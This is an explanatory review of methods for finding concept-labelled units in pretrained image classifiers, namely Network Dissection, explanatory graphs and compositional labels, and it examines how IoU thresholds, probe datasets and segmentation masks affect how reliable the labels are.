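# Concept-labelled hidden units and explanatory graphs: two ways of finding a knowledge hierarchy inside a pretrained image network

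## What would it mean to find knowledge inside a trained image network?

A convolutional network (CNN) is a neural network for images whose layers slide small learned filters over a picture. Engineers train one on many photographs, each with a single label such as "horse" or "kitchen", and adjust its weights until it mostly gives the right label. Although the photographs have no labels for legs, grass, stripes or lamps, filters deep inside the trained network often respond to such things. Two lines of research have tried to identify what these filters detect. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that labels a single filter with the human concept its activity matches best. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018) proposed the explanatory graph, which separates the several object parts each filter responds to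 and links those parts from layer to layer.

Both methods are several years old, but researchers are still working on the problem behind them. *ConceptTracer* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting neurons, lists as a central question whether single neurons respond to single concepts. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) assigns concept labels to the hidden neurons of networks for farm images.

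These methods look for knowledge in a limited sense. A network has knowledge of horses' legs, in this sense, if some identifiable part of it responds when a leg is in the picture and mostly doesn't respond otherwise. The network need not understand what a leg is, and its final decision may ignore that part's response.

### From pixels to a class score

An image network receives a photograph, say of a horse in a field, as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). In the network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, the picture measures 224 by 224 pixels and the first convolutional layer has 96 filters, each a small block of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. The layer places a filter on the top left corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. It then shifts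 the filter two pixels and repeats this until it has covered the whole picture. If the weights match a vertical boundary between dark and light, the sums are high along the horse's legs and near zero in the open sky. The layer replaces negative sums with zero and, in this network, keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood. The resulting 55-by-55 grid is the filter's feature map, and each number in it is an activation.

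The second layer applies its filters to the 96 feature maps, just as the first layer applied its filters to the pixels. A second-layer filter might respond where a vertical edge meets a horizontal one, as at a hoof. After five such layers, each filter in this network produces only a 6 by 6 grid, but each activation in the grid depends on a large region of the photograph, called its receptive field.

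The architecture sets the maximum size of a receptive field, but how much of that area affects a filter's response has to be measured. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, made about 5,000 copies of each test picture, covered a different patch of 11 by 11 pixels in each copy, and recorded which patches changed a filter's response. In the last pooling layer of their network, an activation could in principle depend on a square 195 pixels wide, but the region that affected it was on average 72 pixels wide. On the horse photograph, the larger area would cover roughly most of the scene, and the smaller one roughly the animal's head.

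In the dissection papers, a unit is a filter together with its output channel. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, similarly use "neuron" for a unit or a filter. The explanatory-graph papers use "unit" differently. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, write that a single filter's feature map contains "hundreds of neural units", so a unit is one position in the grid, which this report calls an activation. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier on which much of this research relies, has 256 filters, each with a 13-by-13 feature map. It therefore has 256 units in the dissection papers' sense and 43,264 in the graph papers' sense. Below, "unit" always means the whole filter with its channel.

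It remains to get from units to an answer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, use an arrangement in which this step is easy to follow. For each unit $k$ in the last convolutional layer, the network adds up the activations $f_k(x,y)$ over all positions, which gives one number $F_k$: roughly, how much of that unit's pattern the picture contains. A final linear layer holds a weight $w_k^c$ for every pairing of a unit $k$ with a class $c$, and the score of the class is the weighted sum

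$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k.$$

A last operation, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities: it divides $\exp(S_c)$ by the sum of the exponentials for all classes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three units matter. For the horse photograph, a horse-head unit totals 10, a grass unit 20 and a wheel unit 0. If the weights for "horse" are 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3, the horse score is 5 + 2 + 0 = 7. If the weights for "cow" are 0.1, 0.15 and −0.2, the cow score is 1 + 3 + 0 = 4. If these are the only two classes, the softmax gives "horse" a probability of about 95%. The grass unit raised the cow score by 3 and the horse score by only 2.

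AlexNet and several other networks of the period have fully connected layers between the convolutions and the scores, so the simple reading does not apply to them. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers and retrained the rest of each network. Most networks lost one or two percentage points of accuracy, and AlexNet lost more.

A pretrained network is one whose training is over. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, trained theirs on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, going through the collection 70 times in about twelve days on one graphics card. Network dissection and the explanatory graph both run pictures through the finished network and record its activations without changing its weights. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods passive, in contrast to active ones that build readable parts into a network or its training.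 It warns that a passive explanation is produced separately from the prediction and may misrepresent it.

### Object detectors in a network for scenes

A finding in the 2014 paper on scene networks, published in 2015, set off much of this work. Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture. One had learned to tell apart 1,000 object classes from 1.3 million photographs in the ImageNet collection. The other had learned 205 scene categories, such as bedroom and art gallery, from 2.4 million photographs in the Places collection, without being given any information about objects.

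Scenes were a good choice because their sensible parts are easier to identify in advance than those of objects. The eyes, nose and mouth are the named parts of a face, but other pieces might be more useful for recognising it. A bedroom is made up of things with names, so if a scene network has found the useful parts of its scenes, people ought to be able to recognise them.

The researchers first took scenes that the network classified correctly and removed labelled objects one at a time, always the one whose removal lowered the score least, until the classification failed. In bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases and the window in 21%. Then, for each unit, they collected the 60 images that activated it most strongly and cut them down to the regions that caused the activation. Online workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of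 six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. A unit's precision is the share of its images that fitted the theme. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a precision above 75%.

Among the 256 units in the scene network's last pooling layer, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, with each of the six responding to a different sort of lamp. In the object network, 15 units responded to dogs. Usefulness for the task seems to explain which objects the units detected. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scene photographs, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most informative object for telling scenes apart. However, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues thought these might represent textures or parts, or that learning might have been incomplete.

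Calling a hidden unit a "detector" may claim too much. A precision score based on a unit's 60 strongest images doesn't measure how many lamps fail to activate the lamp unit, or how many other things activate it only slightly less. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, using 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, and then units that network dissection had identified as object detectors in two newer networks. Even the most selective units missed many members of their class, responded to many non-members, or both. Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks learn no object detectors in their hidden layers, which follows if a detector must separate a class from everything else. Their results are still compatible with the more modest claim that the strongest responses of many units share a theme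 people can name.

### Two senses of hierarchy

"Knowledge hierarchy" has two meanings in this literature. In the looser sense, low layers respond to simple things and high layers to complex ones. Zeiler and Fergus observed this by taking the nine strongest activations of a feature map and tracing each back to the pixels responsible by running the network's operations in reverse. Second-layer maps responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, third-layer maps to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer maps to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer maps to whole objects in many poses. The human raters in the scene study reported much the same order. Bau and colleagues, who assigned the labels automatically, also found it, with colours and textures dominating AlexNet's first two layers and more objects and parts appearing in the fifth.

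Since three different procedures agree, this looser hierarchy is fairly secure. For the horse photograph, the lower layers would respond to edges and brown patches, the middle layers to the texture of hide and grass, and the layers near the top to a leg or a head. But the hierarchy describes whole layers, so it doesn't show whether the unit for hide contributes anything to the unit for heads.

In the stricter sense, finding knowledge requires finding links between patterns. Zhang and colleagues link a pattern in one layer to patterns in the layer above when they occur together and keep a consistent displacement from each other across images, and they treat the lower pattern as a component of the higher. In their horse example, one filter may respond to both the head and the neck, so the two patterns must be separated before a link to either makes sense. With such a graph, one could follow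 an edge from an ear to the face it belongs to.

The meaning of such a hierarchy depends on what its edges represent. *ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) scores every filter against a list of human concepts arranged into levels by hand. It links a concept in one filter to a concept in a filter of the next layer when their scores rise and fall together over many images, as measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares orderings and ignores the size of the differences. One example is an edge from "cornered shape" to "digit 7". The networks are small, with three convolutional layers for handwritten digits and five for ten kinds of animal. A correlation between scores would also appear if the two concepts merely tended to occur in the same images, as corners and sevens do.

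### The whole network and the single photograph

When a network labels the horse photograph "horse", someone might want to know why it gave that answer, or what it responds to across all pictures. Wan and colleagues call an explanation of one prediction local and an account of the whole network global. They call explanations that concern a group, such as all horses, semi-local. They count network dissection as global.

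The commonest local explanation is the heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions of a picture on which the prediction depended. In the simple arrangement with one linear layer, it comes from the same numbers as the class score. Instead of adding up each unit over all positions, one adds up all the weighted units at each position:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y).$$

These values sum to $S_c$, so the map divides the score among locations in the image. In the invented example, 5 of the 7 points for "horse" would fall where the horse-head unit was active and 2 on the grass.

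Heat maps can quickly expose a bad classifier. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two systems that both scored well on horse photographs. The heat map for a neural network marked the horse and rider. The map for an older kind of classifier, built on Fisher vectors, was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the older system's "horse" prediction but left the neural network's virtually unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older system's answer from "car" to "horse".

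That case was easy because the location alone showed what the network had used. But a map that marks the horse's head looks the same whether the network responded to the ears, the colour or the bridle. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a woodpecker, the Northern Flicker. The heat map is brightest on the head, around a black eye and a red stripe, but it doesn't show whether colour or shape mattered. Global methods might establish that the network has a unit for red spots, but not whether that unit helped it recognise this bird.

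Achtibat and colleagues combine the two by giving each unit its own heat map and its own share of the score. For the Flicker, the dotted texture of the plumage mattered most, although the ordinary heat map had highlighted the head. They also found that the images that activate a unit most strongly are not always the ones in which it contributes most to the answer, so methods that infer a unit's meaning from its strongest activations can mislead.

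## How is a hidden unit matched to a human concept?

Network dissection treats each hidden unit as a rough way to outline one kind of thing in a picture. If a unit's strongest activity falls on legs often enough, and covers enough of the legs in the whole collection, the method labels the unit "leg". It therefore needs pictures in which somebody has already marked the legs and anything else the unit might respond to.

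### The labelled pictures

Bau and colleagues built their probe dataset, Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), from five existing collections. ADE supplied labels for scenes, objects and parts of objects, Pascal-Context for more objects, Pascal-Part for more parts, OpenSurfaces for materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset for textures. A program added the colour labels by giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

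| Kind of concept | Average pictures per concept | Number of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 |
| Part | 854 | 234 |
| Object | 491 | 584 |
| Texture | 140 | 47 |
| Scene | 38 | 468 |

These counts add up to 1,376, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer account of the method, gives a total of 1,197. That total may count a word only once when it occurs under two headings, as "door" could for a building and a car.

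The five collections used different vocabularies, so the researchers merged labels until each concept corresponded to one English word. They combined synonyms and ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top". They excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", and any label with fewer than ten pictures.

A pixel can carry several labels at once. Pascal-Part has a label "left front cat leg", and Broden labels a black pixel in such a region "cat", "leg" and "black". A unit that is active there could match any of these concepts, and the scoring rule determines which one is assigned to it. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture, so every pixel of a kitchen photograph is labelled "kitchen", even those that show a cat.

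### From activations to a label

The method runs every Broden picture $x$ through the finished network once and records the feature map $A_k(x)$ of every unit $k$. It then sets a threshold $T_k$ for each unit such that only 0.5% of the unit's activations, over all positions in all pictures, exceed it:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.$$

Each feature map in AlexNet's fifth layer has 13 by 13 positions, so 60,000 pictures would produce about ten million activations per unit, and the threshold would keep about 50,000 of them. Because each unit has its own threshold, 0.5% of its positions are active whether its values run into the hundreds or stay below ten, and even if it has no clear preference.

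A 13-by-13 grid can't be compared directly with labels drawn on a full-size picture. The method enlarges the grid to the size of the label mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between neighbouring activations with a smooth blend of their values. It calls the enlarged map $S_k(x)$ and cuts it at the threshold:

$$M_k(x) = \big[\,S_k(x) \geq T_k\,\big].$$

The result is a binary mask that marks the pixels where the unit is strongly active. Its outlines are necessarily coarse. In the VGG-16 network, for example, one activation in the last convolutional layer corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide, so a mask can't follow a leg much thinner than that. Enlarging the activation map places each activation at the centre of its receptive field, but Zhou, Bau and colleagues point out that the part of the image driving the unit may lie slightly off that centre, which would shift the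 mask by a few pixels.

The score compares this mask with the human mask $L_c(x)$ for a concept $c$. It is the intersection over union (IoU), computed over the whole dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The vertical bars denote a number of pixels. The method adds up the shared pixels across all pictures, then the pixels that belong to either mask, and divides the first total by the second, so a picture with a large horse affects the score more than one with a small horse. The totals for a concept leave out pictures that have no labels in that concept's category. For example, an OpenSurfaces photograph with no texture label doesn't count towards the score for "striped", because nobody checked it for stripes.

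Each unit has a score for every concept in Broden. If its highest score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept, and any other concepts above 0.04 are ignored. For each layer, Bau and colleagues count the unique detectors, meaning the different concepts matched to at least one unit, so fifteen dog units add one to the count. To test whether concepts belong to single units, they mix the units of a layer and count again. A layer with more units has more chances to match different concepts, so the measure may favour large networks, as Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge.

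The cut-off of 0.04 is a convention. Bau and colleagues found that changing it alters the number of detectors in each network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still uses this cut-off. It tests 512 directions in ResNet18, each a weighted combination of units, and reports 407 detectors for 269 different concepts.

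IoU has held up well as a measure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six animal pictures and a unit that is active only for the two dogs and the cat. The label "animal" fits every picture that activates the unit, so a test that uses only those pictures rates it as highly as "pet". IoU gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. "Animal" scores lower than "pet" because IoU also counts the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which do not activate the unit.

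The three researchers then damaged the labels of units whose labels were known, either by deleting half of the correct marks at random or by adding an equal number of wrong ones. A sound measure should drop in both cases. Of 18 measures in use or proposed, only five did so reliably, including IoU. The precision score from the 2014 scene study belongs to a type that failed. It used only the pictures that activated a unit most strongly, so adding wrong marks to other pictures left it unchanged.

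### What a score of 0.087 means

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tiny probe dataset contains 100,000 pixels in all. A unit's mask covers 500 of them, which is 0.5%. Human labellers marked 2,000 pixels as "leg", and 200 pixels lie in both masks. The union is 500 + 2,000 − 200 = 2,300 pixels, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{200}{2300} \approx 0.087.$$

That score is more than twice the required 0.04, so the unit is labelled a leg detector if no other concept scores higher. But 300 of its 500 active pixels (60%) lie off the legs, and it misses 1,800 of the 2,000 leg pixels (90%). An overlap of only 97 pixels would also have met the threshold, even though about 80% of the active pixels would then lie off the legs.

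The label still reflects a real preference for legs. If the 500 active pixels were scattered at random, about ten would land on legs and the IoU would be 0.004. A random mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels has an expected IoU of at most about 0.005 for a concept of any size, so a score of 0.04 is at least eight times what chance would give. The name "leg detector" is misleading if it suggests that the unit finds legs, but fair if it means that the unit is active on legs far more often than chance predicts.

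A single score also mixes two kinds of error. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, measure them separately as "activation coverage", the share of the active area that lies on the concept, and "detection accuracy", the share of the concept that the unit covers. In the example these are 40% and 10%. A unit with 500 active pixels, all of them on a concept of 5,750 pixels, would have the same IoU of 0.087, but its activation coverage would be 100% and its detection accuracy just under 9%. People looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly would probably call it an excellent detector.

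### The ceiling that the threshold sets

Some of those leg pixels were bound to be missed, because 500 active pixels can't cover 2,000 leg pixels. Even if all the active pixels lay on legs, the unit would score only 500/2,000 = 0.25.

The same limit applies to every concept. Let $p$ be the share of all pixels where the unit is active and $a$ the share that the concept covers. The two masks can't share more than the smaller of them, and their union can't be smaller than the larger. For a concept that covers more area than the unit's mask, therefore,

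$$\mathrm{IoU} \leq \frac{p}{a} = \frac{0.005}{a}.$$

For a concept that covers less area than the mask, the limit is $a/0.005$ instead. A score above 0.04 is possible only if the concept covers between 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels. If sky filled a fifth of the area in the image collection, a unit that responded only to sky would not be labelled "sky".

| Share of the pixels that the concept covers | Highest IoU, top 0.5% active | Highest IoU, top 1% active | Highest IoU, top 4% active |
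|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9.1% (the average colour) | 0.055 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Colours are the clearest case. Eleven colour names divide up every pixel in Broden, so the average colour covers an eleventh of the area. At the original threshold, even a unit that responded perfectly to a colour of that size could score no more than 0.055, just above the cut-off. The maximum is higher for rarer colours.

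The rule about leaving out pictures makes the ceiling less restrictive for some kinds of concept. The unit's share of the area and the concept's share are both measured only on the pictures that count, and a unit may be far more active there than elsewhere. The 47 textures have about 140 pictures each, or some 6,600 in total, which is roughly a tenth of Broden. If all of a unit's activity fell on these pictures, it would be active on nearly 5% of their area. One texture covers about 2% of that area, so the ceiling would not prevent a match.

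Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested how much the labels depend on the 0.5% threshold. They relabelled the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, using thresholds that kept from 0.25% to 4% of the activations. With thresholds tighter than 0.5%, they identified fewer objects. With looser ones, they matched more units to colours, textures and other general concepts. For example, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses at 0.5%, but at a loose threshold the best label for both was the colour brown. The researchers chose the tight 0.5% setting because they wanted to capture the units' specific preferences.

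It is plausible that, as the paper suggests, the units respond strongly to paintings or horses and more weakly to brown things in general. But the IoU calculation in the table can also shift labels towards brown, because IoU favours concepts about as large as the mask. A wider mask therefore gives large concepts such as brown an advantage over small ones such as horses, even if the order of the unit's preferences stays the same. The test can't separate these two causes. At any one threshold, the label is the best match among concepts of roughly the same size as the mask.

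La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco argue against using only a unit's highest activations. In their experiments, too, changing the threshold changed the kinds of concept matched to units, and they found signs that networks use several activation ranges to make decisions. A layer that is hard to interpret from its highest activations might be easier to interpret from lower ones. The three researchers therefore group each unit's non-zero activations into clusters and label each cluster with a short formula such as "cat and white" instead of a single word.

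Later results from this approach show that a higher IoU does not necessarily mean a better label. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, applied the approach with human masks to 512 units of a ResNet18 trained on scenes. The average IoU was 0.219 for the weakest of five activation clusters and 0.070 for the strongest, but the weakest cluster often received a default label such as "building", which the search assigns when nothing fits. Scores obtained at different thresholds are therefore not comparable, and the strongest activations may have more informative labels despite scoring lowest.

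Reducing activations to on or off also discards information. Oikarinen and colleagues tested each measure on units whose function they knew, such as a classifier's output units, by checking how well it ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, IoU averaged 0.81, and ordinary correlation, which uses the full range of activations, averaged 0.88. They suspect that much of the gap comes from reducing activations to on or off, since no single threshold suits every unit.

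### Masks drawn by another network

Human masks confine the method to pictures that people have labelled in detail. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied a network that generates new pictures of kitchens or churches, which nobody could have labelled in advance. They therefore used a segmentation network, which assigns a category to each pixel, to draw the masks. They also dropped the fixed 0.5%. For each pair of unit and concept, they chose the threshold at which the unit's mask and the concept's mask carried the most information about each other, relative to their combined uncertainty. This lets the size of the unit's mask vary, which removes the ceiling described above. One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables with an IoU of 0.34.

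In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), the group used machine-made masks for classifiers as well and returned to a fixed threshold, now the top 1%. The formula is the same ratio as before, written with probabilities over all positions $p$ in all pictures $x$. Here $s_c(x,p)$ is 1 where the segmentation network finds concept $c$, $a_u(x,p)$ is the enlarged activation of unit $u$, and $t_u$ is its threshold:

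$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P\big[s_c(x,p) \wedge (a_u(x,p) > t_u)\big]}{P\big[s_c(x,p) \vee (a_u(x,p) > t_u)\big]}.$$

The symbols $\wedge$ and $\vee$ mean "and" and "or". Because the segmentation network labels every picture for every concept, this version doesn't need to leave out any pictures, and the ceiling for large concepts is exactly $0.01/a$, twice the old one. The cut-off for a detector stayed at 4%, so a concept can now cover up to a quarter of the area and still be matched to a unit. Detector counts from 2017 and 2020 therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

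Bau and colleagues mainly studied a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 scene categories, which they probed with 36,500 pictures it had not seen in training. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, close to the score of the invented leg unit. Bau and colleagues then used this unit alone to recognise airplane pictures in the ImageNet collection, by checking whether its highest activation exceeded a fixed value. Its average accuracy across airplane and non-airplane pictures, with the two groups weighted equally, was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. So a unit that outlines an object poorly can still be fairly good at detecting whether the object is present.

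The 2020 version scores 1,825 concepts, against 1,197 in Broden, but its vocabulary is narrower. The list has 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours (two short of the stated total). Of the parts, 1,340 are artificial, because the researchers added the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box that encloses each object. A unit that responds to the upper half of a bed can now get a label, for example. Without these halves, about 480 concepts with ordinary names remain. Scenes and textures have been dropped, so a unit that responds to stripes cannot get a label.

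The segmentation network comes from *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) and was trained largely on Broden. Xiao and colleagues merged similar labels, removed rare ones and kept 57,095 pictures. The method therefore still depends on human labelling, which the segmentation network extends to new pictures.

The segmentation network's mean IoU against human masks is only 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials, although it labels 77% of object pixels correctly. The two object figures differ because mean IoU gives all 335 object classes equal weight, while a few common classes such as wall and sky account for most of the pixels. Errors are therefore likely to be concentrated in the rarer objects, and a unit that reliably detects such an object can lose its label because the segmentation network misses it. A unit could also receive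 a wrong label if it and the segmentation network confuse the same two objects.

La Rosa and Gilpin measured how much the source of the masks matters by labelling the same 512 units with human masks and with masks from a newer kind of segmentation network, which can look for anything on a list of words it is given. Both versions used the same pictures and vocabulary. The average scores were close, at 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with machine masks in the strongest cluster. The labels agreed less. The two versions shared 91% of their labels in the second-weakest cluster but only 56% in the strongest, which is the range closest to the one network dissection uses.

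Some of the disagreements are minor, as when one version labels a unit "CD player" and the other "video player". Others come from the segmentation network's mistakes, such as labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines. For 19% of the concepts, the competing labels rarely or never appeared together in the images that activated the unit, and the researchers think most of these cases arose because the vocabulary had no word for the pattern.

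## How accurate are the labels, and what happens when the right word is missing?

The simplest check on a label is to show people the pictures that activate the unit most and ask them whether the word fits. Zhou and colleagues did this for all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on the 205 scene categories of the Places collection.

For comparison, the researchers used human descriptions from the 2014 scene study, in which three people had looked at each unit's strongest image patches, written a short phrase and given a confidence score. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the one with the highest confidence score if the three disagreed. They then asked raters whether the phrase was valid and dropped every unit whose phrase failed. For each remaining unit, online raters saw fifteen pictures with the active patches highlighted, together with one word or phrase, and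 voted yes or no on whether it described most of the patches. Human phrases and dissection labels came in random order, and the raters did not know which was which.

| Layer | Units with a valid human phrase | Yes votes for human phrases | Yes votes for dissection labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
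| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels get better with depth, but their accuracy also varies with the kind of concept. In the fifth layer, the dissection labels received 75% of the votes on object units but only 39% on texture units, where the human phrases received 96%. On the 21 scene units, the dissection labels did slightly better than the human phrases, with 86% against 81%. Some disagreements are about how to describe the same thing. For example, network dissection labelled one fourth-layer unit "crosswalk" and people labelled it "horizontal lines", which may both be fair descriptions.

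The gap between the last two columns is probably somewhat too wide, because the comparison included only units whose human phrase had already passed a check. Both kinds of label probably also got too many yes votes, because raters saw only the pictures that activated a unit most. That test can't catch a word that is too broad, as the pet unit showed.

### Units that the list has no word for

Zhou and colleagues list five ways their method can mislead. A unit that responds to the corner of a room gets no suitable label because Broden has no such concept. A unit for the leg of a wooden stool may overlap too little with "chair" to pass the threshold. The method tests each unit alone, so it misses concepts that several units represent only jointly. The other two problems are the slight displacement of the masks and the advantage large networks have in the count of unique detectors, both described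 above.

Most of these faults make the method find too little. The list leaves out wrong names, which a short vocabulary also produces. If the right word for a unit is missing, the unit can still score above 0.04 with a related word.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects to the scores themselves. Even the best units shown in the original paper reach an IoU of only about 30%, and the paper does not explain why an IoU of 4% is enough to count as a detector. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass that threshold. Only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, while as many as 37 units match "airplane".

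The overlaps are low partly because the activation threshold caps most scores, so 30% is better than it sounds. The typical score is more worrying. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes and found that the best single-word labels had a mean IoU of 0.059, barely above the cut-off.

The share of units that pass is harder to judge. Freiesleben doesn't report it, and we can't work it out from the ratio that Zhou and colleagues report for each network, because that ratio divides the number of different concepts by the number of units, and several units can share a concept. There is little reason to expect a network trained on scenes to develop a unit for every texture in Broden. Zhou and colleagues also found almost no colour units in a network trained to colour grey pictures, which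 had never received colour as input. The three quarters of concepts that matched no unit are therefore evidence against the idea that networks learn human concepts in general, but not strong evidence about whether the labels that units did receive are right.

Zhou and colleagues defend the cut-off by pointing to the stable ranking of the networks described above. That ranking supports a claim such as "ResNet has more detectors than AlexNet", but not the label of a single unit. A unit with an IoU of 0.045 is a "lamp detector" at one cut-off and has no label at a slightly higher one, so Freiesleben's objection still holds for individual labels. He also doubts that labelled units play the role in the network that their names suggest, which experiments that switch units off can test.

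### Other pictures, other labels

Broden combines several picture collections, and a unit's label may depend on which collection is used. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this on a ResNet18 trained on scenes. They labelled 123 of its units twice with network dissection, once with the 19,733 pictures from ADE20k and once with the 10,103 from Pascal. Sixty of these units received very different labels. The table shows five of the ten examples they give.

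| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | IoU of the ADE20k label | IoU of the Pascal label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | airplane | 0.071 | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | television | 0.193 | 0.086 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two pairs as the same or similar concepts and the other three as very different. When they checked how well a unit matched its label from the other collection, the score was usually below 0.04, which suggests that most units were not responding to both concepts, such as horses and pool tables.

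They suspect that the cause is a difference in content between the datasets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those from ADE20k. The activation threshold makes this worse because it always keeps the top 0.5% of activations. A horse unit therefore still produces a mask when the pictures contain hardly any horses, and the mask covers whatever activates the unit most strongly after horses.

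The label "pool table" is especially suspect. It was the most common single term among the 512 units that Mu and Andreas labelled, with 15 units. La Rosa and Gilpin probed a network trained only to tell bird species apart and found "pool table" among the best matches for its strongest activations, with an IoU of 0.328. All three groups used pictures from ADE20k. Something about the pool tables in those pictures, perhaps their large uniform surfaces, seems more likely to explain the matches than a bird classifier having learned to detect pool tables.

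Ramaswamy and colleagues advise researchers to probe a network with pictures similar to those it was trained on, but acknowledge that few collections have the necessary labels. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead reports how uncertain a label is. It measures the label's stability by bootstrapping (drawing many new samples from the same data) and gives each unit a set of possible concepts, with a statistical guarantee on the probability that the set contains the true one. Resampling can't add horses to a collection that lacks them, though, so a label that looks stable within one collection may still change in another.

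### Concepts that are harder to learn than scenes

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that Broden's concepts were typically harder to learn than scene classes. We would expect the opposite if a network recognised a bedroom partly by its bed. They trained a linear classifier for each concept and scene class on features that a ResNet18 had learned from ImageNet. They scored each classifier by normalised average precision, which measures how well it ranks pictures that contain the concept above those that don't, adjusted so that rare and common concepts are comparable. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the 365 scene classes.

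They then picked ten scene classes at random and, for each class, took the five concepts given the most weight by a related method that breaks the network's predictions down into concepts. In every class, at least one of these concepts was harder to learn than the class itself. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%. But "roller coaster", "hot tub" and "playground" were all easier to learn than their class, "water park", which scored 38.3%.

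The comparison somewhat favours the classes. Their scores come from a whole network trained on scene photographs, of which Places365 has 1.6 million. The concept classifiers adjusted only a single layer and had far fewer labelled examples, on average 491 pictures per object. Features from a network trained on scenes gave much the same result, which rules out one possible cause but not the shortage of examples. A concept's low score may therefore mean that Broden has too few pictures of it. Even so, a fivefold difference in the median is large, and it weakens the idea that a network first detects the toilet and then uses it to classify the scene as a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend that explanations use only concepts that are easy to learn.

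### Combining words into formulas

When no single word fits a unit, a combination of words might. Mu and Andreas extended network dissection by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. These operations work on the concepts' masks, pixel by pixel. The mask for "water OR river" contains every pixel with either label, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue ones.

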